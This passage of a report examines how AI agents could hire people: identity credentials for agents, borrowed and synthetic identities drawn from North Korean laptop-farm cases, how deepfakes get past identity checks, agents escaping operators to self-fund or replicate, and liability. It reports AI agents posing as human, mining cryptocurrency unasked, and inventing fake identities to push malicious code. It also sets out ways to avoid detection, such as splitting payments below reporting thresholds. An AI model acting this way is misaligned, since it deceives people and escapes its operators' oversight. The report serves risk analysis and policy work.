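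The paper also counts two fully autonomous donations in one place but says in another that only one agent completed a transaction autonomously. The agent it praises for finishing the whole process, which chose the Electronic Frontier Foundation, stopped before the last click to ask for permission, and the researchers gave it. A human made the Wikimedia payment. Only the gift to Médecins Sans Frontières may have needed no human after the prompt, and the paper includes no transcript of that run.

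A Claude model called Claudius ran the shop in Anthropic's office, but every Claude set-up that Cesarano and colleagues tested refused to spend $5. They conclude that the ability to spend is a privilege that comes from a powerful organisation. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic had told Claudius its job was to run a shop, whereas a message from a stranger containing somebody else's card number looks a lot like fraud. The refusals were sensible, but they offer little protection against an operator who has set up an agent to pay people. Luna and Bengt, for example, readily spent their operator's money.

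In the successful runs, the browser agent typed a researcher's card details into two charities' websites, and both accepted them. In one trial, the main obstacle was a cookie notice that covered the card fields. Its button was partly off the screen, so the agent had to zoom out to dismiss it. Nothing on the page established whether the cardholder was filling in the form.

### Could the agent carry its own identification?

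The bank's checks and the card schemes all lead to a human or a company. Other proposals would identify the agent as well.

Payment and identity companies use the phrase "know your agent", by analogy with know-your-customer checks, for a process in which a company registers an agent, checks the business that runs it and issues a credential that shops can verify. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes a broader system that gives each running copy of an AI system an identifier. The identifier could link to information about the underlying model, the people responsible for it and any past incidents.

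A third proposal, authenticated delegation, focuses on permission. Tobin South and colleagues described it in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). It builds on the technology that lets people log in to one website with their account from another. The user has a token that proves who she is, and the agent has one that describes it. The user then issues a third token, which authorizes the agent to act for her and specifies what it may do and for how long. A website can check all three tokens before it lets the agent act.

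The table shows what each proposal could have told Vadim when Bengt hired him.

| Proposal | What Vadim could have learned | What he still would not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Know your agent | That Bengt was an AI agent run by Andon Labs, a company somebody had checked | Whether Andon Labs had approved the job |
| Agent ID | Which model Bengt used, and whether anyone had reported problems with it | Whether it had permission to hire him |
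| Authenticated delegation | That Andon Labs had authorised Bengt to hire people, and any limit on what it could spend | Whether anyone was supervising it |

For a contractor, the operator's name is probably the most useful item, because the operator is the one who can owe the money. An honest operator also benefits, because the marketplace can admit the operator's agent without treating it as a suspicious script, and can block one badly behaved agent without banning the whole company. One practical difficulty would be that a phone call has no standard place to show a credential. Bengt hired Vadim by phone, though Bengt could have sent him a link.

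None of the three would have revealed that GPT-4 was an AI in the TaskRabbit test, because an agent that poses as a human can leave the credential out. The worker would have learned nothing from its absence, because human customers don't carry agent credentials either.

A website could ask every customer without an agent credential to prove that they are human, so that not having one would suggest the customer is human. That would bring back document and face checks for every human customer, including people who only want some furniture assembled. A person acting as a front for an agent could still pass those checks and then hand over the account.

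As a less burdensome first step, a marketplace such as RentAHuman could require a credential from anyone who posts through its programmatic channels, and show workers the operator's name. An agent could still avoid this by posting through the ordinary website, as a human would. But honest operators would have little reason to do that, especially if identified agents got higher spending limits, so the platform would have fewer unexplained accounts to examine.

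## Can an AI system act under a person's identity?

An AI agent could act in a person's name with their permission, as human assistants often do when they book a director's flights or answer her letters. This becomes a problem when a bank, a registry or a worker relies on the name and is wrong about who is using it. For example, the Stockholm regulators were wrong about who was writing to them when the café agent Mona used the names of two employees.

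How long such an arrangement lasts depends largely on what the named person knows.

### Five kinds of borrowed identity

| Identity | What the person knows | What the person supplies | What the person risks | How it tends to come apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing partner | That an AI system is in control, and what it is trying to do | A name, signatures and continuing help | The debts, the taxes and any prosecution | The partner backs out or tells somebody |
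| Paid front | That someone else is using the name, though perhaps not who | Documents, a face for the camera, often a bank account | Prosecution, in return for a fee | A bank asks about the business, or police search the front's home |
| Deceived helper | A false story about the purpose | An address, an errand or the use of an account | Frozen money and awkward questions | The helper or the helper's bank notices that the story doesn't fit |
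| Victim of theft | Nothing | Personal details, without consent | Tax demands and a damaged credit record | The victim finds out, or a face fails to match |
| Invented person | Nobody exists to know anything | Nothing | Nothing | Someone looks for the person in official records |

A willing partner is the most useful of these to an AI agent, because she can take a call from the bank and give sensible answers. She also has the most power over the agent, because the company and the account are legally hers and the agent can't sue her if she keeps the money.

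An invented person can't betray whoever uses the identity, but the identity works only where nobody checks it closely. The invented name "Mary Brown" was enough in the TaskRabbit test because a working debit card came with it. To pass a bank's identity checks, criminals often combine true and false details, such as a real person's tax number and a made-up name, into what FinCEN (2024) calls a synthetic identity.

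### North Koreans in American jobs

The best-documented human precedent is a North Korean scheme in which programmers take remote jobs under other people's names. Sanctions forbid American companies to hire them. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government receives 85 to 90 per cent of what they earn, according to VOA's *DOJ charges 14 in North Korean IT worker scheme*. Although the programmers pose as workers rather than employers, their problem is much like an AI agent's. They can do the job but have no identity that the company would accept.

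The scheme depends on helpers inside the United States. A company that hires a remote programmer usually ships a laptop to the new employee's address. A helper receives the laptop there and keeps it online. The programmer then controls it from abroad, so the work seems to come from the helper's house. Investigators call a house full of these machines a laptop farm.

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm in Arizona that helped North Korean programmers get jobs at 309 American companies under 68 stolen identities, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). She took some of the wages into her own bank accounts, forged payroll cheques and sent 49 laptops and other devices overseas. When investigators searched her home in October 2023, they found more than 90 laptops, with notes recording the company and identity linked to each. Fortune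 (2025) reports that she charged the programmers $176,850. A judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

Kejia Wang of New Jersey was closer to a partner. He went to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, published in April 2026. He also supervised at least five other helpers, who together kept hundreds of company laptops at home. He and one of them, Zhenxing Wang, set up shell companies so the programmers would appear to work for ordinary American firms. The companies had no staff and did no business, yet their accounts took in millions of dollars. Any bank that checked who owned them would have found two real men with genuine identity documents.

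The Justice Department reported that three other Americans, who pleaded guilty in Georgia in November 2025, had lent their own identities to programmers they knew were abroad. Two of them also showed up for drug tests in the programmers' place. One of the men, Alexander Travis, was a serving soldier.

Matthew Knoot of Nashville received laptops addressed to "Andrew M.", a real man whose identity the group had stolen. The employers reported most or all of the wages to the tax office in Andrew M.'s name, according to the Justice Department's May 2026 announcement, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. It also covers Erick Prince, whose company supplied "certified" programmers to American firms. Knoot and Prince each received 18 months in prison.

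| Case | US companies | Identities | Earnings | Paid to US helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 309 | 68, stolen | More than $17 million | $176,850 |
| Wang and Wang | More than 100 | At least 80, stolen | More than $5 million | Nearly $700,000, among six people |
| The three men in Georgia | Not stated | Their own | About $1.28 million | At least $59,347 |
| Prince and others | More than 64 | False and stolen | More than $943,000 | $89,000, to Prince |
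| Knoot | At least 4 | 1, stolen | More than $250,000 | $15,100 |
| Ohio indictment, October 2026 (allegations) | More than 70 | Stolen or fabricated | About $3 million | Not stated |

Identities are also traded wholesale. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website where programmers abroad could buy or rent them. He managed as many as 871 identities and was sentenced to 60 months in prison in February 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

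The helpers took between about 1 per cent of the earnings, in Chapman's case, and 14 per cent, in the Wangs'. Travis received about $51,000 over three years, but the other two men in Georgia made only $4,500 and $3,450. The $50,000 that Marc Andreessen sent to the chatbot Truth Terminal is about six times what those two made together. The price of renting a name is therefore no great obstacle for an AI agent, though finding someone willing and keeping them willing is harder.

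These cases are probably a small part of the whole. CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* puts the total for all the programmers at $350 million to $800 million a year as of 2024. The cases in the table add up to about $27 million over several years, less than a tenth of the low estimate for a single year. Unless the estimate is much too high, most of the programmers are still at work.

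### How the schemes came to light

In July 2024 KnowBe4, a security-training company, found that a programmer it had just hired was North Korean. The usual hiring checks had not revealed this. The company had interviewed him four times by video, run a background check and confirmed that he looked like the photograph on his application, according to Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024).

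KnowBe4's *Incident Report Summary* explains that the applicant's background check came back clear because the identity belonged to a real American. Such a check shows whether a name has a clean record, but not whether the applicant is the person with that name. The photograph was a stock picture that someone had altered with AI to resemble the applicant. Security software exposed him by detecting suspicious activity on his new laptop, and he became evasive when the security team called to offer help.

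Frank on Fraud (2025), retelling a Bloomberg report, writes that Amazon caught a contractor hired by an outside staffing firm because his keystrokes arrived slightly later than they should have from a laptop in Arizona. He was controlling the laptop from much further away. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said the company would not have found him if it had not already been looking for North Koreans.

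In June 2025, the hiring team at Nisos, a firm that investigates such schemes for clients, grew suspicious of an applicant because of small inconsistencies (Nisos, *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms*). The firm followed the trail to a laptop farm and recognised several other American companies among the victims. When it later asked for its laptop back, the man gave a return address that matched neither his CV nor the place where Nisos had sent the machine. Most employers know much less about these schemes than Nisos does. *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026) reports that even a federal agency had hired one of the programmers.

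Many of the schemes ran for years. Prince's lasted from 2020 to 2024, and prosecutors say the one in Ohio ran from 2019 to 2026. But once investigators reach a helper's house, they can disrupt many jobs at once. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI searched more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices. The searches put every job that ran through those homes at risk, however good the programmer's false papers were.

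### What a remote identity check tests

Banks and marketplaces often check identity without meeting the customer. This remote identity proofing usually involves scanning a document and then a live face. FinCEN notes that the Department of Homeland Security has been testing how well commercial systems detect fake documents, match selfies and test for liveness.

1. The customer photographs a passport or driving licence. Software looks for signs of alteration and compares the printed details with each other, and sometimes with official records.
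2. The customer takes a selfie. Software scores how closely the face resembles the one on the document and accepts it if the score is high enough.
3. The system tests whether a live person is in front of the camera at that moment. It may ask the customer to turn her head, or look for signs of a mask, a screen or a recording.

Someone using an unaltered stolen passport should pass the document check but fail the face comparison. Someone using an invented identity needs a forged document and a face that matches it. A person paid to act as a front can use her own document and face, so even a perfect identity check would accept her.

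Generative AI has made identity forgeries cheaper. Banks reported more suspected deepfakes (realistic but false images, video or audio) during 2023 and 2024, and FinCEN issued an alert about them in November 2024. Criminals had altered or generated pictures for driving licences and passports. Some had opened accounts with identities that the banks suspected were AI-made, then used the accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of fraud. We can't tell from these reports how often such forgeries succeed, because banks report only the ones they notice.

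According to FinCEN, banks often notice fake identity documents when they re-check the paperwork used to open an account. An image search may show that the customer's face comes from an online gallery of generated faces, or the person in the photograph may look too old or too young for the stated birth date. In other cases, banks look again because of suspicious activity, such as a rapid series of payments from a new account. FinCEN recommends live video or audio checks, but accepts that a fraudster may be able to respond with synthetic video. Those responses may contain inconsistencies, and FinCEN treats repeated "technical glitches" during a check as a warning sign.

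More recent official evidence comes mainly from the North Korean cases. In January 2025, the FBI warned that the programmers were swapping faces in video interviews (FBI, 2025). In July 2026, a group of governments published a joint warning, *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (FBI, 2026). Its warning signs include video that looks manipulated or generated, documents that appear to have been edited, and several accounts opened with the same document. It urges platforms to review documents strictly and to interview people in person.

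A stricter check also flags more honest customers. Suppose 100,000 people apply for accounts and 100 of them use forgeries. If the software catches 95 per cent of the forgeries and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it will stop 95 forgers and 999 honest people. More than nine in ten of the people it stops will be honest, and somebody has to deal with their complaints. A bank can loosen the check to flag fewer honest people, but more forgeries will then get through.

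Some countermeasures work even when a forged document looks real. Modern passports contain a chip with data that the issuing country has digitally signed, and a forger can't produce that signature with an image generator. Many driving licences have no such chip, though. Platforms can also check that the name on an account matches the name on the bank account that receives the money, which is cheap and catches even people with convincing documents.

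Tests that rely on a flaw in current deepfakes tend to become outdated. In July 2025 the FBI (2025) suggested asking an applicant to wave a hand in front of his face, because this might make a generated video malfunction. It would be unwise to rely on that now. The same guidance suggests in-person fingerprinting or drug tests, which are harder to fake, but the two men in Georgia had already got round that by taking the tests themselves. Keeping a picture from the interview and comparing it with the person at later meetings works better against a stand-in, because the same stand-in would have to attend each time.

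The programmers have moved towards hiring real people. In an October 2026 notice that Greig quotes, the FBI describes them paying Americans to appear on camera, verify fraudulent identities or give fingerprints. VOA reports that, according to the Ohio indictment, conspirators abroad told a helper to hire an actor for an in-person interview. Real people cost more than generated video and can talk to the police, so if the programmers hire them anyway, the checks on synthetic faces are probably having some effect.

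### Passing on the money

A money mule is someone who receives money and passes it on for somebody else. Chapman did this when she took programmers' wages into her own accounts and sent them abroad. According to the July 2026 FBI alert, the employer usually pays into a third person's account, and that person keeps part of each payment as a fee and forwards the rest. Like a front, a mule is useful because her bank has already checked who she is.

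Recruiters look for people who need money. Greig reports that the FBI has seen the North Koreans discuss where best to meet Americans "facing financial stress". The North Koreans offer freelance work that sounds dull, and often claim to be East Asians who need a temporary presence in the United States, or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. Other criminals recruit mules through adverts for home-based "payment processing" jobs or through online romances.

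The share of mules who know what they are doing is hard to establish, and there is no reliable figure for it. The FBI describes the North Koreans' American helpers as both "witting and unwitting" but gives no number for either. Mules who are caught have a strong reason to claim ignorance, and those who really were ignorant may never learn that they were mules. Many are probably somewhere in between. Someone who keeps a tenth of a stranger's wages for forwarding the rest may not know that the stranger is North Korean, but she is unlikely to think the arrangement is normal.

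A money mule could collect an AI agent's earnings or pay its contractors. A contractor who received $25 from a woman in Ohio would have no reason to suspect that software was behind the payment, though her bank might become suspicious if the money left her account within hours of arriving.

The agent would also have to trust her. Suppose she keeps $100 of every $1,000 she forwards. If she kept a whole payment instead, she would gain an extra $900, as much as she would earn by forwarding the next nine. She therefore has a reason to stay honest only while she expects more than nine further payments. Smaller payments would reduce what the agent could lose each time, but if her percentage stayed the same, so would that threshold. The North Koreans have had the same problem. They have responded by hiring Americans to visit laptop farm operators at home and intimidate them, according to the FBI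 notice. An AI agent could in principle hire someone to do this too, but it would be asking a stranger to commit a serious and very visible crime.

### What an AI system could copy

The scheme is most relevant here where the North Koreans act as employers. They pay freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or nearby countries, to apply for jobs, sit interviews and, increasingly, do the work itself for a fraction of the salary. Many of the people they pay in America do not know who is paying them. So a hidden party can recruit and pay people across borders for years, using messages, cover stories and modest fees. An AI agent can already write the messages, and one listing on RentAHuman has offered money to anyone willing to pose as somebody else in work meetings.

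Employers also check applicants more closely than applicants check them. An employer doesn't have to take delivery of a work laptop or pass a drug test. Luna filled shop assistant posts after interviewing with its camera off, whereas a programmer who refused to appear on video would immediately look suspicious. The clues that exposed the contractor at Amazon and the applicant at Nisos would therefore not exist if an AI agent were doing the hiring. The agent would still face checks by the bank, the tax office and, in some countries, the companies register. The identity tasks in RepliBench, a British government set of tests, offer some evidence on whether a model could pass these checks without a human front.

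Much of what made the scheme last would be hard for an AI agent to reproduce. The programmers often live in groups of four or five in China or Russia, according to Fortune, and a government backs them. In 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned ten people over the scheme, according to CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme*. That government can lose a hundred laptops and try again. It can also keep its people out of reach, and eight of the Wangs' co-defendants were still at large in April 2026. Kejia Wang was connected to the scheme partly through an old classmate, and an AI agent would have no such personal ties. If it acted without its operator's consent, it would also have no state to protect it.

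An AI agent would have some advantages over the programmers, such as being able to keep the same manner around the clock. The programmers share identities within a team, so the July 2026 alert lists as a warning sign an account whose user seems to be a different person at different times of day. An agent would still have to remember its false biography, which may be difficult, since Luna couldn't keep track of a staff handbook.

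The law would treat an AI agent's helpers much as it treated Chapman. In the American cases, helpers were mostly convicted of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, money laundering or identity theft. None of those offences depends on whom the helper is assisting. Someone who knowingly lied to a bank on behalf of an AI agent could face similar charges, and claiming that the agent planned it all would be a poor defence.

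Victims of identity theft are the least protected. Americans can lock their identities in E-Verify, a government system that employers use to check whether a new hire may work, and the FBI recommends doing so. A lock would have been some help to Andrew M., because the thieves were using his name to get a job. It would not help someone whose name an AI agent had put on a company's tax application in order to hire people. That person might first learn of the company when the IRS wrote to ask for its payroll taxes.

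## Could an AI system do this without its operator's consent?

Andon Labs wanted Luna to hire staff and gave it money for that purpose. But an agent might also hire people without its operator's approval. It could use the operator's card, or escape the operator's control and get its own money and identity. Researchers worry more about the second case, because the operator could no longer stop the agent by cancelling the card.

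### The chain and its odds

An agent that has broken away would need to do five things to hire someone:

1. obtain money;
2. hold the money where it can spend it;
3. acquire a name that workers and intermediaries will accept;
4. recruit a worker;
5. pay the worker.

It would also have to keep running all this time without anybody noticing and stopping it.

AI systems have managed versions of most of these steps, usually with human help, but an agent likely to succeed at each step could still be unlikely to complete all five. If its chance of success at each step were 80 per cent, its chance of completing all five would be 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is made up, as nobody has measured the real ones.

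However, the agent may be able to retry a failed step, for example by going to another marketplace if one turns it away. If it has three independent tries at each step, it fails a step only if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8 per cent. It would then complete each step 99.2 per cent of the time and all five about 96 per cent of the time.

The 96 per cent figure is too high because real tries are not independent. For one thing, they can fail for the same reason. If a bank rejects an application because no human is behind it, two more banks will probably reject it too. If the 80 per cent at the third step is the chance that anyone at all would accept the agent's name, more tries at that step would not help, and the overall chance would fall to 77 per cent.

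A failure can also alert someone. A marketplace that catches a false profile may block the payment card and warn other firms or the police, which could end the whole attempt. The table shows the effect of this if the agent gets up to three tries per step.

| Chance that a failed try ends the whole attempt | Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.2% | 96% |
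| 10% | 97.0% | 86% |
| 50% | 88.8% | 55% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 33% |

The agent is equally skilled in every row, so its chance of success varies only with how people react to its failures. Their reaction matters less as the agent improves, because it fails less often. With a 95 per cent chance of success at each step, it would complete all five steps about 77 per cent of the time even if any failure ended the attempt.

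An agent that misuses its operator's card needs far fewer steps, because the operator has already supplied the money, the account and the name. It only has to recruit a worker and pay them. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of working and the agent could not retry, it would succeed 64 per cent of the time. Bengt, for example, could have hired a second man for a job that Andon Labs knew nothing about. The operator would receive the bill, though, and is the person most likely to object.

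### An agent that pays its own way

In 2024, METR, the non-profit testing group formerly called ARC Evals, analysed the concern that AI systems outside anyone's control could pay for their own computing and copy themselves, which it called "rogue replication". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* calls such systems "unstoppable autonomous agents" and notes that one could escape from a restricted environment or be built to persist.

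*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument in more detail and presents such agents as a near-term possibility. It describes four levels of independence, each with a different way of stopping the agent.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computing that a sponsor provides | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws its passwords |
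| 2. Self-funding | Hold money and earn enough to cover its costs | The company hosting it shuts down the machine or account |
| 3. Replicating | Rent new machines and move its keys and memory to them | People remove copies faster than it makes them |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own code and strategy when conditions change | The same, but it may adapt to each countermeasure |

The agents in this report are mostly at the first level. To reach the second, an agent's expected revenue must at least equal its operating costs:

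E[R] ≥ C<sub>inf</sub> + C<sub>tool</sub> + C<sub>cloud</sub> + C<sub>tx</sub> + C<sub>retry</sub>

The terms on the right are the costs of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed work.

Two examples cited by Qu and colleagues suggest how little money an agent could have left for hiring. One agent reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. A different system reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 a week. An agent with those earnings and that running cost would have about $32 left, enough to hire one contractor a week at RentAHuman's median of $25 if the other four costs were almost nothing.

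Their main evidence that agents could not yet support themselves was a low early score on the Remote Labor Index, but scores have since risen sharply. Their other doubts have held up better. Small mistakes build up over long tasks, and an agent that edits its own instructions can break something that used to work.

At the third level, the agent survives if it makes copies faster than people remove them. Suppose each copy makes another every ten days on average, and people shut each one down after an average of twenty days. The number of copies would double about every two weeks. If people shut each copy down after an average of only five days, the number would halve about every week. Even when the number is expected to grow, an agent starting from a single copy would have a 50 per cent chance of dying out, because people might shut down the early copies before they had multiplied.

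This calculation assumes that people find the copies one at a time. Copies that share a wallet or a hosting company could all disappear at once, like the jobs run from a single laptop farm. Separate wallets would protect the copies better, but Qu and colleagues expect the early versions to share their income with the developer, because developers would want to profit. A developer who shares a wallet with the copies can cut off their funds by emptying it.

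An agent of this kind would therefore probably start with somebody's consent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly warns that people could lose control of AI systems by deliberately releasing highly autonomous ones. A developer who launches an agent, takes a share of its earnings and later loses interest has not approved each hire, but cannot reasonably claim that the agent acted alone.

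### What the tests measure

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, built RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks that measure the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the tasks include buying computing from a cloud provider and passing the KYC checks that give access to financial services. The tasks are simplified versions of the real actions.

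AISI compared older and newer models on 11 of the tasks, which cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, installing a copy of the model on it, and keeping that copy running. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

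The chain calculation should not use an average of 60 per cent as the chance of success at each step, because that chance can vary between tasks. A model that always passed seven of the eleven tasks and always failed the other four would average 64 per cent, but it could never finish a chain that needed any of those four.

The models did best at obtaining computing and money, and had more trouble installing copies and keeping access to the machines. This is less reassuring for hiring than for replication, because an agent needs money to pay a courier but doesn't need to copy itself. AISI reports its results by stage and gives no separate score for identity checks (KYC), which would be the most relevant result here. A model could therefore score high on obtaining money and computing but low on passing those checks.

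How hard it is to obtain weights also depends on the model. An agent would have to steal the weights of a closed model, which its developer keeps private, but anyone can download those of an open-weight model. AISI, citing outside data, put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. An agent could therefore use a less capable open model to avoid both the theft and the risk that a developer cuts it off.

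AISI considered these models unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions. It also says in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could do so, or that it would try without being told to. The scores are from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

Evidence from other studies is inconclusive. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results were informative about real deployments. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "Speculative" because there were only two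 studies and their results conflicted.

That rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, and none of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to the real world. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities. A conclusive test of whether an agent could set itself up as an independent employer would require letting it do so.

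### Would an agent try?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists autonomous replication and evading oversight among the capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds earning or seizing money. The latter also calls for research on propensities, meaning how often and why AI systems use such capabilities. An agent able to hire people in secret is much less worrying if it never does. Two incidents provide some evidence about these propensities.

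*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on training an AI agent called ROME, reports that the agent used some of the computing power to mine cryptocurrency during a training run on Alibaba Cloud servers, although none of its tasks called for this. Mining could be a first step towards acting as an employer because it is a way to obtain money, but the paper's account of the incident does not say whose wallet the coins would have gone to, or that the agent planned to spend them. It describes the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries many actions and the successful ones become more likely.

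In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that during a cyber-security test, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

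This incident is relevant to the third step, acquiring a usable name. The agent invented people without being instructed to, and used them on a website that doesn't require a passport to open an account. A human who carefully reviewed the invented people's requests still rejected them. No money changed hands in the incident, so we can't tell from it whether the agent could have got a false name past a bank.

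It is also weak evidence that an agent would pursue money for its own ends, because the agent was trying to complete the task AISI had given it. AISI had switched off some of the developers' safety filters, allowed open internet access and not told the agent to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI does not yet know how far the agent thought it was in a fictional exercise. But ordinary instructions could have a similar effect. An agent told to make a shop profitable by Friday might decide that the quickest way involved people its operator had not agreed to pay.

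The incident also complicates the chain calculation. In that calculation, a failed attempt was either harmless or fatal to the effort. In the incident, one agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and reused them, so an earlier attempt made later ones easier.

### Would anybody notice?

An operator can switch off any agent at the first level, but it first has to know that there is a reason to. Suppose an agent with its operator's card hires four people a day at $25 each, and the operator reads the statement once a month. The agent could pay 120 people, a total of $3,000, before the operator saw the first charge. A daily spending alert would catch this much sooner, and a list of approved payees would prevent it.

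Payments also leave records, either on a bank statement or on a public ledger. Small sums make these records less conspicuous. It would take 200 payments of $25 to reach the $5,000 reporting threshold for American banks. The records would be more useful once somebody had started to investigate, as in the North Korean cases.

Workers can also report the job. An agent that splits $5,000 into 200 errands, each for a different contractor, is harder for a bank to spot but more likely to be reported by a worker. If each contractor has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the job to someone who acts on it, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent with ten contractors and 87 per cent with 200.

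The real chance may be well below 1 per cent, though, since the TaskRabbit worker and Vadim both went ahead despite their suspicions. A contractor who is paid on time has little to complain about, and may not know that the client's operator would object. She would be far more likely to contact the marketplace if the agent failed to pay. An agent trying to stay unnoticed would therefore have a strong reason to treat its workers well.

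A willing accomplice could make detection less likely by telling the workers a believable story. But the agent would no longer be acting alone, and investigators could question the accomplice.

The time people take to detect unauthorised activity varies widely. At AISI, the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and a general security alert revealed it on the morning of 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. *Let It Flow* reports that the team received firewall alerts but at first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. The team recognised the agent's involvement only after the problem had recurred in several runs and they had compared the times with the logs.

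Discovering an agent's role can take even longer when the victim doesn't run the agent. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes an attack on the software registry RubyGems in May 2026 that independent researchers only later linked to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI was still investigating in November. These attacks on computer systems were conspicuous, and an agent that paid somebody to collect a parcel would attract less attention.

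Three days is long enough for an agent to get an errand done. The TaskRabbit worker opened an account for GPT-4 about a quarter of an hour after his first message. But it is too short to employ a shop assistant, who expects wages every week. An agent acting without consent is therefore much more likely to manage a few one-off jobs than to keep permanent staff.

Firms that deal with agents could shorten the delay. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes that know-your-agent checks should cover how a human can pause an agent and withdraw its authority, and should continue after registration because agents change their tools and models. It also recommends requiring evidence that links each action to a user's instruction. This last requirement would be the most useful against an agent misusing its operator's card. The agent would pass a check that covered only whether it had a genuine operator and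 valid permission to spend, but it could not produce an instruction to hire anyone.

### Who would be liable?

An operator who did not consent to a hire may still have to pay for it. As Dickinson Wright explains, American law generally treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can bind its user to a contract that no human reviewed. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave, rejecting the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own answers.

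If an agent hires a courier with its operator's card, the courier can probably claim her $25 from the operator. The owner of a stolen card would have a much better defence, because the owner never put the agent to work.

Criminal liability is harder to establish. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, generally requires that a person acted knowingly or intentionally, so an operator that did not know its agent was breaking into a payment system may not meet that test. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, arguing that a company cannot escape responsibility by saying that an AI did it. OpenAI is contesting the claim.

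Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close this gap. On 1 October 2026 they announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The conditions differ for the two groups, as MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains:

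- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer would be liable for failing to build in reasonable safeguards against hacking, if it knew or had reason to know that the agent was capable of it.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop operators and developers who commit or attempt such offences.

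The phrase about an agent "recklessly" causing damage could be difficult to apply. Recklessness normally means that somebody knew of a risk and took it anyway, and a court would have to decide whether that test applies to the software or to its operator. The developer's duty raises a different problem for open-weight models. AISI notes that users can remove these models' safeguards quickly and cheaply, so a court might have to decide whether safeguards that are so easy to remove are reasonable.

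The bill concerns hacking, so it would cover only part of what an agent might do to become an employer.

| What the agent does | Would the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Hires a courier with its operator's card, without approval | No, because there is no hacking |
| Earns money by selling designs and pays contractors with it | No |
| Breaks into a company's systems and pays contractors with what it steals | Yes, to an operator or developer that meets the conditions |
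| Does the same after its operator has disappeared | In practice, only to the developer |

The Act probably doesn't need to cover the cases in the first two rows, since ordinary contract law can deal with an unwanted $25 bill. But the Act also wouldn't cover an agent that earned its own money and had no traceable operator, and there might be nobody to hold liable under contract law either.

The bill faces political obstacles. Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). MeriTalk notes that President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. The bill had not become law by 9 November. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, the senators will have to introduce it again.
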